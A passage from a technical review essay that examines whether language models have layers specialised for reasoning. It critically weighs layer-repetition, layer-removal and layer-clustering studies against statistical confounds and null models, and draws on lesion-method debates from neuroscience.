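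Their solution was to mix the repeated output with the original. In the simplest version, the model averages the state after the normal pass with the states after each extra pass, so the result moves only part of the way toward the repeated output. With mixing, the best block in Gemma 2 2B was layers 10 to 13, and WinoGrande accuracy rose to 69.53%. They had chosen that block using WinoGrande itself, and they kept it fixed for the other benchmarks. GSM8K accuracy rose from 25.0% to between 26.0% and 26.4%, depending on the mixing method. Most of the gains were smaller than the error bars, and Llama 3 8B improved on some tasks and got worse on others. Adding random noise of the same size generally did worse than repetition, so the extra pass probably does something more useful than randomly perturbing the activations.

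Sukthanker and Cameron (2026), in *There Is No Free Loop*, tested Qwen3-8B, a much stronger model. They chose which layers to repeat by measuring how well the model predicted held-out reasoning text, without using the test questions. Repetition increased the number of layer passes from 36 to 45. Accuracy rose from 89.4% to 91.4% on GSM8K (p = 0.06) and from 76.0% to 76.6% on MATH-500, a set of harder maths problems (p = 0.74). Neither change was statistically significant.

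### Seventeen questions

A sweep usually relies on very few questions to limit the computation it needs. *CircuitProbe* (Panuganti, 2026) tried to avoid sweeps by predicting from activation statistics which layers to repeat. The method looks for places where the size of each layer's change to the residual stream stabilizes, and for layers that change it unusually strongly. In nine models, it predicted a "reasoning circuit" early in the stack and another right at the end, neither near Ng's band.

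The most striking confirmation came from Mistral 7B, in which Panuganti tested 12 blocks. Repeating three layers, starting at layer 2, raised the model's score on a reasoning probe from 29.4% to 70.6%. But the same repetition lowered its score on a broader 250-question benchmark from 52.8% to 47.2%.

Panuganti does not state how many questions the probe contained, but its scores are all multiples of 1/17. If there were 17 questions, Mistral went from 5 correct answers to 12. The 76% and 94% that xlayn reports for another model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, are also consistent with 13 and 16 correct answers out of 17.

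We should expect some improvement from picking the best of 12 settings, even if none of them does anything useful. Suppose each setting randomly changes which questions Mistral gets right, and each answer has a 5/17 chance of being correct. The number of correct answers then varies around 5 with a standard deviation of √(17 × 5/17 × 12/17) ≈ 1.9. The best of 12 such scores averages about 8, an apparent gain of about 3 questions, or 18 percentage points. The chance gain would be smaller if most answers stayed the same from one setting to the next, and larger if the unmodified model scored low by chance.

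Mistral's winning block gained 7 questions, not 3. Under the same assumptions, the best of 12 useless settings would do that well less than 1% of the time, so repetition probably changed how Mistral handled those particular questions. The 250-question result suggests that the change was not a general improvement in reasoning. Panuganti's explanation is that repetition strengthens reasoning but may disrupt broader skills such as instruction following and formatting. However, the benchmark contains only reasoning tasks (school maths, logical deduction, causal judgement and working out dates), and the scoring program only checked whether the right answer appeared in the text, so a general gain of anything like 41 points would have shown up.

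The results for other models on the same benchmark were mostly small.

| Model | Parameters | Correct out of 250, unmodified | Correct with repetition | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 100 | 106 | +6 |
| TinyLlama | 1.1 billion | 41 | 66 | +25 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 150 | 151 | +1 |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 123 | 135 | +12 |
| Mistral | 7.2 billion | 132 | 118 | −14 |
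| Qwen2.5 | 7.6 billion | 126 | 122 | −4 |

Only TinyLlama's change is clearly larger than chance would explain. Panuganti concludes that repetition helps models below about 3 billion parameters and harms larger ones. Ng's theory predicts the opposite, although none of these follow-ups tested a model as large as his.

The evidence for sharp borders is weaker still. Panuganti and xlayn both claim that moving a block by one layer removes or reverses the benefit. But Panuganti's sweeps of Mistral and Qwen2.5-7B used starting points five layers apart, so they could not have detected a border one layer wide. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe score was 100% with the block that started at layer 3 and 94.1% with the block that started at layer 8. Panuganti cites this drop as confirmation of a precise border, but it is a difference of one question. Panuganti also counts CircuitProbe's prediction for Mistral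 as a success, although it predicted that the early circuit would start at layer 3 and the winning block started at layer 2. If a one-layer shift removed or reversed the benefit, that prediction should have failed.

### Ng's defence

Ng chose from 3,240 settings using even fewer arithmetic questions, although EQ-Bench gave him a second measure. If all those settings were useless and their scores were independent, the best would still score about 3.5 standard deviations above the average. The real figure would be lower, because neighbouring settings repeat nearly the same layers and so their scores are not independent. For the same reason, a patch of good scores on Ng's maps is less convincing than it looks. If repeating layers 35 to 43 happens to turn two wrong answers into right ones, repeating layers 35 to 44 may well do the same.

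Using the same questions to choose a block and to measure its benefit would be circular analysis. Glasser and colleagues avoided this problem by testing their borders on new people.

Ng chose the block using only arithmetic and EQ-Bench, not the leaderboard tasks. Picking the best-scoring block therefore did not inflate the leaderboard gains, which makes his result better evidence than a probe score, however large.

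But the leaderboard tested only one block. To show that the borders are real, Ng would have had to submit neighbouring blocks as well, such as layers 44 to 50 or 40 to 60, and find that they did worse. The fresh data support the claim that repeating layers 45 to 51 helps a little, but they do not show that layer 45 belongs to a circuit that excludes layer 44.

### What a gain from repetition can show

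Suppose the selection problem were solved and a block reliably improved reasoning when it ran twice. It still would not follow that reasoning happens there. Let h be the residual stream as it enters the block, and let Δ(h) be everything the block adds to it. After one pass the stream is h + Δ(h), and after two passes it is

h + Δ(h) + Δ(h + Δ(h))

If the first pass changes the stream only slightly, the last term is close to Δ(h), and repetition roughly doubles the block's normal contribution. For this to help, the block must be able to process its own output, the later layers must be able to use the result, and a stronger contribution must suit the task. Blocks that do many kinds of work could meet these conditions, including one that sharpens the model's choice between candidate answers.

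Repeating a block that carries out a step of reasoning may produce a wrong answer. Suppose a model working on 17 × 6 − 4 has reached 102 and the next block subtracts 4. Running that block twice would give 94 instead of 98. A block that only made the number 102 easier for later layers to use could run twice without harm. Real layers do not divide the work so neatly, but the example shows why a repetition test can miss a block that reasons and pick out one that doesn't. One possible reason that repeating a single layer fails is that the next layer can use its output but the layer itself cannot.

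Repetition can raise a score in several other ways. A commenter on xlayn's post suggested that training may have left the model with a mechanism that holds back its reasoning, and that repeating the layers breaks that mechanism. Sukthanker and Cameron found that many repeated blocks improved the model's predictions of text only by making it less overconfident, so they corrected for this before choosing a block.

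Small models often repeat themselves until they run out of tokens and never give an answer. A 0.8-billion-parameter model trained with a repeated block averaged 48% on maths, compared with 44% for an otherwise identical twin without one. A simple rule that made the twin stop reasoning and answer before it ran out of tokens raised its score to 54%. When both models followed the rule, the one with the repeated block still led by 57.3% to 54.8%, even though the twin could use the same amount of computation by writing longer answers. So the repeated block did more than help this model finish its answers. The same approach produced no significant gain at 4 or 9 billion parameters.

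If running a band of layers twice specifically improved reasoning, the gains should be largest on tasks that require reasoning. *Training-Free Looped Transformers* (2026) reports the largest and most reliable gains on knowledge-heavy multiple-choice tests. In a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, a block of four layers worked best, and performance dropped sharply with six or more. These results fit a general-purpose middle stage at least as well as a reasoning band, but they don't rule one out, because some of the questions also require reasoning.

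A model's training history also affects whether repetition works. *From Growing to Looping* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2026) compared standard models with depth-grown ones, which start training with few layers and add more by copying their middle layers. The finished models have the same number of layers, and every layer has its own weights. Repeating four middle layers rarely helped the standard models, but it as much as doubled the grown models' accuracy on a task that involves copying words. Copying layers during training seems to have left neighbouring blocks similar enough to process each other's output. If so, the effect of repeating layers reflects how the model was built as well as what those layers do.

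Kapl and colleagues then trained 1.7-billion-parameter models with a repeated block during a final, maths-heavy stage. In a grown model, the GSM8K score rose from 13.3% to 17.4% when layers 8 to 11 were repeated, and to 15.5% when layers 12 to 15 were. On a set of simple reasoning tasks, such as tracking the value of a variable, repeating layers 12 to 15 helped more, raising the score from 52.6% to 56.6%, compared with 54.8% for layers 8 to 11. The differences are small, but they don't point to a single best location for reasoning.

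A spoken-dialogue model shows a sharper division. *Thinking in Depth, Speaking Directly* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added a trained loop to the 28-layer language part of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which has to process how people speak as well as what they say. Looping layers 9 to 11 scored 6.3 points higher than looping layers 15 to 17 on understanding the speaker's voice, and 3.6 points higher on reasoning about it. Looping layers 15 to 17 was better for the style of the replies. This resembles a double dissociation, with each band helping a different skill. Layers 9 to 11 are hardly a reasoning area, though, because looping them helped understanding more than reasoning. Cai and colleagues think an early loop works better partly because information about the voice fades in later layers.

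They also tested whether the extra passes would help without the training. The finished model runs its loop four times, and they replaced some of those passes with passes through the original, untrained layers 9 to 11. This worked little better than skipping those passes. Replies made better use of the speaker's voice as more passes used the trained layers, so the benefit came from what the layers had learned as a loop. The experiment therefore identifies a good place to teach the model something new, which may not be where the original model did its reasoning.

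## What happens when layers are removed?

Running a band of layers twice shows at most that a second pass helps. To find out whether a model needs a layer, researchers remove it and test the model again. In some models, removing one particular layer ruins performance on maths but does much less harm to performance on trivia, which is the most direct evidence for specialised reasoning layers. It is harder to tell whether the missing layer did the reasoning or whether long calculations are just easy to disrupt.

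### Skipping, averaging and patching

A skipped layer adds nothing to the residual stream. In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) skip a layer by setting all its weights to zero. Other methods replace the layer's output with its average output (mean ablation) or its output from another prompt (patching).

These methods can give different results. Suppose a layer adds 10 to one of the numbers in the stream on every prompt, then adds 1 more if the correct answer is even or subtracts 1 if it is odd. Skipping the layer removes the 10 along with the information about the answer, so later layers receive a value far below those they received in training. Mean ablation keeps the 10 and removes only the information. If skipping lowers the score and mean ablation doesn't, the later layers needed the constant but not the information.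 Patching in the output from a prompt with the opposite kind of answer supplies false information, which may lower the score more than removing the information does.

Researchers also remove smaller parts, such as attention heads that interact strongly or neurons tied to one kind of task, but most evidence about depth comes from skipping whole layers.

### Early pruning work

Before anyone looked for reasoning layers this way, several groups had found that models can work without a surprising number of their layers, as Csordás and colleagues review. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov and colleagues removed half of a model's layers with little effect on its MMLU score, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Lad and colleagues found that models tolerate skipping a layer or swapping two neighbouring layers, except near the start and end of the stack. Sun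 and colleagues reported similar robustness in *Transformer Layers as Painters*.

On most tasks, the results of swapping layers are evidence against Ng's comparison of layers to the steps of a recipe. Maths was the exception in all three papers. It may depend on special layers or on the order of layers, or performance on maths may be easier to disrupt than performance on the other tasks.

### The layers that matter most for maths

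Nepal and colleagues skipped the layers of Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B one at a time. They did this for four versions of each model: the base model, one tuned to follow instructions, one trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model, and one trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They tested each version on 1,000 GSM8K problems, the 500 problems in MATH500, which are harder, and 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, a test of factual recall.

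Apart from the very early layers, which are needed for any text, the most damaging layers to remove were layer 23 in Qwen and layers 15 and 18 in Llama. Removing these layers reduced maths accuracy by 60–80%, while the largest falls on TriviaQA were 10–30%. The same layers were critical in nearly every version and at every level of difficulty. Nepal and colleagues conclude that layers specialised for mathematical reasoning emerge in pre-training, the initial phase of learning from large amounts of text, and remain after later training.

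Agreement between versions of a model is weaker evidence than agreement between independently trained models, because the versions all descend from the same pre-trained weights. Llama's critical layers also do not form an unbroken band, and they seem to do different kinds of work. At layer 15, attention and the feed-forward part both contributed to the loss. At layer 18, removing attention had little effect, while removing the feed-forward part did almost as much damage as removing the whole layer.

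Song and colleagues saw GSM8K losses of 50 percentage points or more at scattered layers of Qwen3-8B, such as 6, 23 and 35, whether the prompt contained one worked example or four. They also tested the model with and without its thinking mode, in which it writes a long chain of thought before answering. Middle and deep layers mattered in both modes, but Song and colleagues do not quantify any change in which layers mattered most.

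Layer 35 is the last of the model's 36 layers, counting from 0, so it can affect the rest of the solution only through the choice of the next token. Song and colleagues removed its 32 attention heads one at a time and found that removing certain heads lowered the score by about 60 points, while removing most heads lowered it little or not at all. A layer that can only adjust the next token is an unlikely place for a chain of reasoning within one pass, though a bad adjustment at every token could easily spoil a written solution.

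*What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* bases its claim about late layers on a similar test of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a 28-layer model for text and images. The researchers skipped each layer in turn while the model solved text-only problems from GSM8K and MATH500. Layers 19 to 27, the last third of the model, mattered most. They include layer 23, which Nepal and colleagues identified, but this is not independent confirmation, because the language part of Qwen2.5-VL started from Qwen2.5 weights. The researchers also cut off every answer after 128 tokens, whereas Nepal and colleagues allowed 8,000. Many solutions to competition problems are longer than 128 tokens, so a removal that only made the model wordier would have raised the error rate.

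The same study places vision in early and middle layers, but this does not establish half of a double dissociation, because the researchers tested vision by swapping image tokens rather than skipping layers. They replaced the image's tokens at one layer with those of a different image and checked whether the answer changed. Once the model has copied what it needs from the image tokens to the text tokens, the swap has no effect, even if later layers are still processing what the image contained.

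Two other experiments in the study do not show that reasoning is specific to the late layers. In the first, the researchers ran reinforcement learning with one third of the layers frozen. Ordinary training raised the score on text-only maths from 26 to 34. With the late third frozen, the score still reached 34, although the researchers describe a pronounced drop in reasoning. It reached 38 with the middle third frozen and 36 with the early third frozen. In the second experiment, they transplanted layers from models trained with reinforcement learning into the versions from before that training. In one of three model families, transplanting the early third alone raised the maths score by 19 points, and transplanting the late third alone raised it by 4. In the other two, the early and late thirds had nearly equal effects. Both experiments test where training makes a difference, and the model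 may not reason in those same layers.

| Study | Model | Layers in the model | Most damaging layers to remove for maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nepal and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-7B | 28 | 23 |
| Nepal and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 15 and 18 |
| Song and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 36 | Several, including 6, 23 and 35 |
| Song and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | Early and middle layers |
| *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28 | 19–27 |

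The critical layers are about halfway up in Llama and about four-fifths of the way up in Qwen-2.5, so if they are reasoning areas, their location differs between the two model families.

### Long answers magnify small damage

A written solution usually fails if any step is wrong. Suppose an intact model gets 1% of steps wrong, and skipping some layer raises this to 5% for every kind of step. If the errors are independent and the model never corrects them, its accuracy on a task of n steps is (1 − e)ⁿ, where e is the error rate per step.

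| Steps in the task | Accuracy of the intact model | Accuracy with the layer skipped | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% | 4% |
| 5 | 95% | 77% | 19% |
| 10 | 90% | 60% | 34% |
| 30 | 74% | 21% | 71% |

The loss on the 30-step task is as large as the losses Nepal and colleagues found in maths, although the layer in this example has no special connection to reasoning.

Compounding errors can also make one layer stand out. Suppose that skipping layer A raises the error rate per step to 2% and skipping layer B raises it to 5%. On a one-step task the scores are 98% and 95%, and a plot of accuracy against depth looks nearly flat. On a 30-step task the scores are 55% and 21%, so layer B looks critical even though the two layers differ only in how much general damage skipping them does.

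The psychologist Karl Lashley described a similar pattern in rats in 1930. According to *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010), damage to more than 15% of a rat's cortex, in any location, made it worse at running a complex maze, but damage to as much as half of the cortex did not affect its performance in a simpler maze.

Nepal and colleagues' trivia test does not control for this, because it needs far fewer dependent steps. They told the Qwen models to reason step by step about maths but, in most versions, to answer trivia "directly and concisely". The scoring was also more forgiving for trivia, where an answer counted if the right name appeared anywhere in the response. The difference in prompts is not the whole explanation, since the distilled models and the base version of Llama received the same step-by-step instructions for both tasks. But reasoning step by step about who wrote a novel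 does not create a chain in which each step depends on the last.

Sample answers suggest what the models lose when a layer is removed. One problem says that Joy reads 8 pages in 20 minutes and asks how many hours she needs for 120 pages. The answer is 5. Without layer 23, Qwen correctly found that Joy reads 0.4 pages per minute, but then calculated 120/0.4 as 2,400 instead of 300, made another mistake converting minutes to hours, and answered 30. Without layer 15, Llama calculated 20/8 as 4 and later turned 480 minutes into 96 hours. Both answers follow a sound plan but get the arithmetic wrong. Two examples prove little, but these suggest that the models make more errors per step. If these layers are specialised at all, it may be for calculation.

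Song and colleagues provide better evidence that the length of the output matters. They removed layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored the same MMLU questions in different ways. When they compared the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers, only the first few layers mattered much. When the model had to generate its answer as text, removing middle and deep layers also caused large losses. They conclude from the generation results that multi-step reasoning needs the model's full depth. The losses could equally occur because generating text gives a damaged model more chances to go wrong.

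A comparison of two maths tests supports the same conclusion. Removing a layer lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by at most 6 to 8 points on MathQA, a multiple-choice test scored using the model's probabilities, compared with 60 or more on GSM8K, where the model wrote out its solutions. Part of this gap may arise because the model's MathQA score started closer to chance and had less room to fall.

Song and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B was more robust with thinking mode on, which compounding alone does not explain. Thinking mode makes answers much longer, so a fixed error rate per step should make the model more fragile. However, a model can correct its earlier errors during a long chain of reasoning, and the formula does not account for this.

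### Do later layers build on earlier ones?

If a band works through a chain of steps, its later layers must use the results of its earlier ones. Csordás and colleagues tested for this in Llama 3.1 70B. They skipped a layer and measured how much the contribution of every later layer changed. Let c be what a later layer adds to the stream in a normal run, and c′ what it adds after the skip. The score is

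‖c − c′‖ / ‖c‖

which is 0 if the contribution stays the same and 1 if the change is as large as the contribution itself. They took the largest value over all tokens in ten GSM8K problems, so that dependencies which arise only occasionally would still show up.

Skipping a layer in the first half of the stack greatly changed what later layers contributed. Skipping one in the second half changed this much less, even though those layers mattered just as much for the next token. So the later layers seem to make largely separate adjustments to one prediction. Csordás and colleagues applied the model's output matrix to the residual stream at intermediate layers, and the leading candidates for the next token began to match the final ones at about the halfway point too.

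This fits poorly with Ng's theory of indivisible circuits. His block of layers 45 to 51 lies in the second half of an 80-layer model, and Llama 3.1 70B also has 80 layers. However, the two models come from different families, and one Qwen model, Qwen3-32B, was an exception. Its early layers hardly built on one another's results from previous tokens. It started to combine information across tokens around layer 40, and most of this happened in a single layer. That change looks more like a border than anything in Llama, but it marks where information moves between tokens, which every task requires.

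Csordás and colleagues also tested whether models carry out the steps of a calculation in order, at increasing depths. If a model did this for a sum, the later numbers would still matter in deeper layers than the earlier ones. To see how long each number mattered, the researchers replaced the residual stream at its token with an average over many problems, one layer at a time. In Llama, all the numbers mattered until about the middle of the stack and then stopped mattering together, so there was no sign that the model did later operations in deeper layers. Small models that they trained from scratch on arithmetic did use deeper layers for later steps, so transformers can work this way.

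Where layers did use one another's output directly, they were not always neighbours, which fits a network better than an area.

### Unfamiliar inputs and compensation

Skipping a layer disturbs the layers above it, and some layers cause more disturbance than others just because they add more to the residual stream. Csordás and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 70B, the size of each layer's contribution relative to the stream is fairly steady through the first half, drops sharply around the middle, and rises again in the last few layers. To show that a layer's information matters, an experimenter would have to compare the effect of skipping it with the effect of a random change of the same size.

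The opposite problem is that the rest of the model can make up for a missing layer. The model's weights stay the same, so it cannot relearn a skill as a patient might, but later layers respond to whatever is in the stream and can repair some of the damage. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath and colleagues found that when they removed one attention layer from a language model, another layer compensated. Csordás and colleagues' score cannot distinguish a repair from a disruption, because it measures only how much a later layer's contribution changes. Removing several neighbouring layers together can reveal the effect of losing a layer that the others would otherwise compensate for, but it also makes the stream less like anything the later layers received in training.

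### Misleading lesions in systems that people understand

Even a double dissociation doesn't prove that two tasks rely on separate modules. In 1995, the psychologist David Plaut reported one in a network that had no such modules. McClelland and Lupyan, in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, explain how it arose. The network learned to map a word's spelling to its meaning. Concrete words such as "cat" had more features of meaning than abstract words such as "fact", so they benefited more from feedback connections that helped the network settle on the right meaning. Damage to those connections therefore hurt performance more on concrete words, while damage to the connections from spelling to meaning hurt it more on abstract words.

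Two real patients had shown the same pattern. One read 67% of concrete words and 13% of abstract words, while the other read 36% of concrete words and 55% of abstract words. Plaut's network used the same parts for both kinds of word, although the usual inference from this pattern would be that the brain has a separate module for each.

*Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) repeated the experiment in a simpler network, removing connections at random from 100 copies. Damage to the connections between spelling and meaning usually hurt abstract words more, but at every level of damage some copies showed the reverse. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* (Juola and Plunkett, 2000) explains apparent double dissociations in its own network as the two tails of a bell curve. Anyone who skips each of 36 layers and reports the two most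 lopsided results could similarly mistake chance variation for a double dissociation.

Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005), thinks accidents of this kind occur in networks so small that single units have too much influence. In larger networks, he finds, they become single dissociations, in which the items the network learned best survive longest. He accepts Plaut's main result but attributes the dispute to the word "module", since the two damaged sites did contribute differently to the two kinds of word. This is a fair point, and it limits what Plaut's example implies for layers. A reliable double dissociation in a large language model would be good evidence that two bands contribute differently to two tasks. It would not show what either band is for, just as processing concrete words was not the function of the feedback connections in Plaut's network.

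The type of damage can also matter more than its location. McClelland and Lupyan trained a single network to form past tenses. When it learned with 80% of its connections missing, it got 75% of regular verbs and 22% of irregular verbs right. When it had all its connections but its training examples often lacked the regular ending, it got 38% of regular verbs and 97% of irregular verbs right. This is a reason to distrust comparisons that use different methods to disrupt different abilities, as in the study of vision and reasoning.

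Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the lesion method to a simulation of the chip that ran early Atari games. They removed its transistors one at a time and checked whether Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall would still start. Removing any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any of another 1,565 had no effect. Some of the rest were necessary for only one game. Those needed only for Donkey Kong carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that the game happened to use, so a researcher who concluded that they were specific to Donkey Kong would be wrong.

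GSM8K, like a video game, involves several operations, including reading, planning, arithmetic and formatting the answer. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would be more informative if the chip repeated a single operation. The equivalent for a language model could be a one-step deduction with a one-token answer. They also concede that removing a larger unit, such as the whole graphics chip, might roughly separate functions, but they deny that this would amount to understanding. The band hypothesis requires only a rough separation, so that objection does not refute it.

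Knowing where a function is may not help researchers change it either. Earlier researchers had used activation patching to find the layers that seemed to store a fact, then edited the weights there to change the model's output. Hase and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that the patching results told them almost nothing about which layer was best to edit. Edits could work well in layers where patching had found little.

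### What lesions can still establish

Davies defends lesion studies on the grounds that no evidence in psychology logically implies a theory. A double dissociation doesn't logically imply separate modules either, so researchers have to ask which explanation best accounts for all the evidence. Chater, discussing reading disorders, denies that double dissociations can reliably reveal the structure of the mind, but notes that even a single dissociation can count against a particular theory.

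Single-layer results are evidence against the view that all layers matter equally for maths, and the isolated peaks in Llama and Qwen3-8B are evidence against one unbroken band of critical layers. They are much weaker evidence that the critical layers are selective for reasoning, because general damage to the model explains most of the same results.

Lesion studies of patients also rely on two assumptions that are less of a problem for models. The first is that damage removes parts of the system without adding new ones, which is certain when a model's weights are frozen. The second is that all healthy people have the same mental architecture. Researchers don't need an equivalent assumption for models, because they can test the same model before and after damaging it. They can also add the controls that the maths studies lack.

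| Problem | Control | Result that would favour a reasoning layer |
|---|---|---|
| **Errors accumulate in long answers** | A task without reasoning but with as many dependent steps, such as copying a long list, and reasoning questions with one-token answers | Reasoning falls further at the same length, and falls even on one-token answers |
| Reasoning tasks are harder | A control task on which the intact model scores the same | The control survives, and removing some other layer has the reverse effect |
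| Later layers receive unfamiliar inputs | Mean ablation, and random changes of the same size | The loss persists with mean ablation and exceeds the loss from random changes |
| Other layers compensate | Removal of neighbouring layers together | The joint loss is larger than the single losses predict, and only for reasoning |
| Scoring and cut-offs distort the result | Scoring by probabilities as well as by written answers, with generous length limits | The same layers matter under both |
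| Some layers stand out by chance | One set of problems to choose the layers and a new set to test them | The loss reappears on the new problems |

The copying task would be the most informative addition. If skipping a layer causes only general damage, accuracy should fall at the same rate for copying as for reasoning as length increases. None of the three maths studies made this comparison, so a general rise in errors could still explain their largest drops in accuracy.

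## Can clustering the layers reveal a functional area?

Removing a layer can cause damage that has little to do with the layer's function. Clustering avoids this problem because it leaves the model intact. Researchers record each layer's activations while the model processes text, measure how similar the layers are to one another, and look for groups of similar layers. These groups are often unbroken runs, as the band hypothesis predicts, but layers would form such runs even if none of them had a special function.

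### From activations to clusters

The first step is to run a set of prompts through the model and record the residual stream after every layer. Nicolini (2026), in *The hidden graphs behind residual connections*, stacks the vectors for all the tokens at layer i into one table, xᵢ, and compares two layers by their cosine similarity:

cos(i, j) = ⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩ / (‖xᵢ‖ ‖xⱼ‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖xᵢ‖ is the length of the table treated as one long vector. The score is 1 if the two layers' vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

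The main alternative is centered kernel alignment (CKA). If Xᵢ is the same table with each column's average subtracted, then

CKA(i, j) = ‖XⱼᵀXᵢ‖² / (‖XᵢᵀXᵢ‖ ‖XⱼᵀXⱼ‖)

CKA measures whether inputs that are close together at one layer are also close together at another. Rotating all the vectors at a layer doesn't change CKA, so two layers can have a CKA of 1 even if the cosine similarity between their vectors is near 0.

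Comparing every pair of layers in an 80-layer model gives an 80 × 80 similarity matrix, like those neuroscientists compute from the activity of brain regions. Each layer becomes a node in a network, and each similarity becomes the strength of a link. An algorithm then divides the layers into communities, either by maximising modularity or by spectral clustering, which requires the researcher to choose the number of communities in advance. Deng and Jin, in *The Connectome of a Large Language Model*, apply the same tools within each layer of two small Gemma 3 models, with 16,384 features per layer as the nodes.

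When neighbouring layers resemble each other, they form a square block along the diagonal of the similarity matrix. *CAST* (2025) finds three such blocks, for early, middle and late layers. A similarity matrix cannot confirm that these phases "represent fundamentally different computational operations", although the paper takes the clear borders between the blocks as confirmation.

### What a block means

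The residual stream is a running sum, so two layers will be similar if the layers between them add little to it. Nicolini works out the exact relationship. Let ρ be the length of everything added between layers i and j, divided by the length of the stream at layer i, and let φ be the angle between the stream and the addition. Then

cos(i, j) = (1 + ρ cos φ) / √(1 + ρ² + 2ρ cos φ)

If a layer's addition to the stream is a fifth as long as the stream and at right angles to it, the cosine similarity between the stream before and after is 1/√1.04, or about 0.98. A block in a cosine matrix is therefore a run of layers over which the stream changes direction slowly. Nicolini describes the middle layers on such a plateau as "not deciding much", which would be strange for a reasoning area. But a small change can still matter, since correcting a wrong answer might alter only a small part of the vector.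 So a block isn't evidence either way about whether its layers do reasoning.

The score also doesn't identify which features two sets of representations share, as *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) notes when using CKA to compare separately trained models. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares 14 models in pairs and concludes that models can have similar representations but differ in their reasoning. The same is presumably possible for two layers.

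Layers in the same cluster are not interchangeable either. In *Beyond Adjacent Layers*, Usama and Jung (2026) clustered the layers of thirteen models to make the models smaller. They kept one layer from each cluster, deleted the others and briefly retrained what was left. The choice of layer made a large difference in Llama 3.1 8B, although they describe the layers in a cluster as functionally equivalent. The model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) was 450 when they kept the layer most similar to the rest of its cluster, and 35 when they kept the layer that changed its input most. The full model's perplexity was 6.4.

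In Qwen2.5-7B, one of Usama and Jung's clusters also combines the first three layers with the last few, which almost certainly do different work. If this model is like the ones Lad and colleagues studied, the first layers assemble words and the last ones sharpen the choice of the next token. Usama and Jung think these layers cluster together because the way transformers normalise each layer's input pushes the late layers back towards the part of the space that the early ones occupy.

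### Clusters with no function at all

The main objection to reading functions into blocks comes from a simple example. Suppose the stream starts at zero and every layer adds an update of length 1 in a random direction. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random directions are almost exactly at right angles, so the squared lengths add up. After a layers the stream has length √a, and after b layers it has length √b. The later stream contains everything in the earlier one plus some unrelated updates, so the product of the two is a. If a is below b, their cosine similarity is

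a / (√a × √b) = √(a/b)

This similarity is 0.71 for layers 4 and 8, and 0.95 for layers 40 and 44. Both pairs are four layers apart. The later pair is more alike only because the four extra updates are half of all updates in the stream at layer 8, but one in eleven at layer 44. Nicolini's formula gives the same result when the updates are unrelated (cos φ = 0).

It is easy to find clusters in this stack. Start a group at layer 1, keep adding layers as long as their similarity to the group's first layer is above some cut-off, and then start the next group. With 80 layers, the result is:

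| Lowest similarity allowed | Number of groups | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 1–4, 5–20, 21–80 |
| 0.7 | 6 | 1–2, 3–6, 7–14, 15–30, 31–63, 64–80 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1, 2–3, 4–6, 7–10, 11–17, 18–28, 29–45, 46–71, 72–80 |

None of these groups has a function, although each is an unbroken run of layers. The lowest cut-off even divides the stack into an early, a middle and a late phase.

Updates in real models vary in size, and an abrupt drop, like the one halfway up Llama 3.1 70B, can create what looks like a sharp border. Suppose a model's updates are all unrelated, but each is 30% as long as the stream in the first half of the stack and 10% as long in the second. Two layers ten apart would then have a similarity of 0.65 in the first half and 0.95 in the second, and a clustering algorithm could easily put a border between the halves. That border would reflect a real difference in how much the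 layers add to the stream, but the clusters would carry no information about what the additions are for.

A random stack can also produce a result similar to Usama and Jung's main one. They counted the pairs of layers with a CKA of at least 0.8, found 3.6 to 15.9 times as many non-adjacent pairs as adjacent ones, and concluded that similarity between layers is not local. In Qwen2.5-7B, they counted 125 non-adjacent pairs and 26 adjacent ones. But a 28-layer model has 351 non-adjacent pairs and only 27 adjacent ones, so 36% of the non-adjacent pairs passed the threshold, compared with 96% of the adjacent ones. The √(a/b) formula gives 107 non-adjacent pairs and 26 adjacent ones at or above 0.8 for a 28-layer stack of unrelated updates. The comparison is only rough, because the formula is for cosine similarity and Usama and Jung used CKA.

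CKA scores are also inflated when there are few inputs. Usama and Jung averaged each of 512 texts into a single vector, which in Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 numbers. If those vectors were pure noise, unrelated from layer to layer, CKA would still be about 3,584 / (3,584 + 512), or 0.88. Real activations vary mainly along far fewer directions, so the inflation must be smaller, and most pairs of layers in Qwen2.5-7B did score below 0.8. But a score of 0.8 means little without knowing the score that noise would produce. In SmolLM3-3B, which had the highest ratio of all, 590 of the 630 pairs passed the threshold, so at that level the whole model is one block.

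The resemblance between the first and last layers is harder to explain by accumulation alone. In a random stack of 28 layers, the similarity between layers 1 and 28 would be only 0.19, so they would not fall in the same cluster.

### Null models

To find out which clusters are meaningful, researchers need a null model, a stack of layers with the same general build as the real one but no functional areas. Clusters in the real model are informative only if they are sharper than those in the null model or in different places. Researchers can build a null model in at least two ways, and a third control removes the accumulation from the data.

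| Control | How it works | What it can rule out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | Give the same architecture random weights and run the same prompts | Blocks that come from the architecture alone | Training changes the size of the updates, so this control may be too easy to beat |
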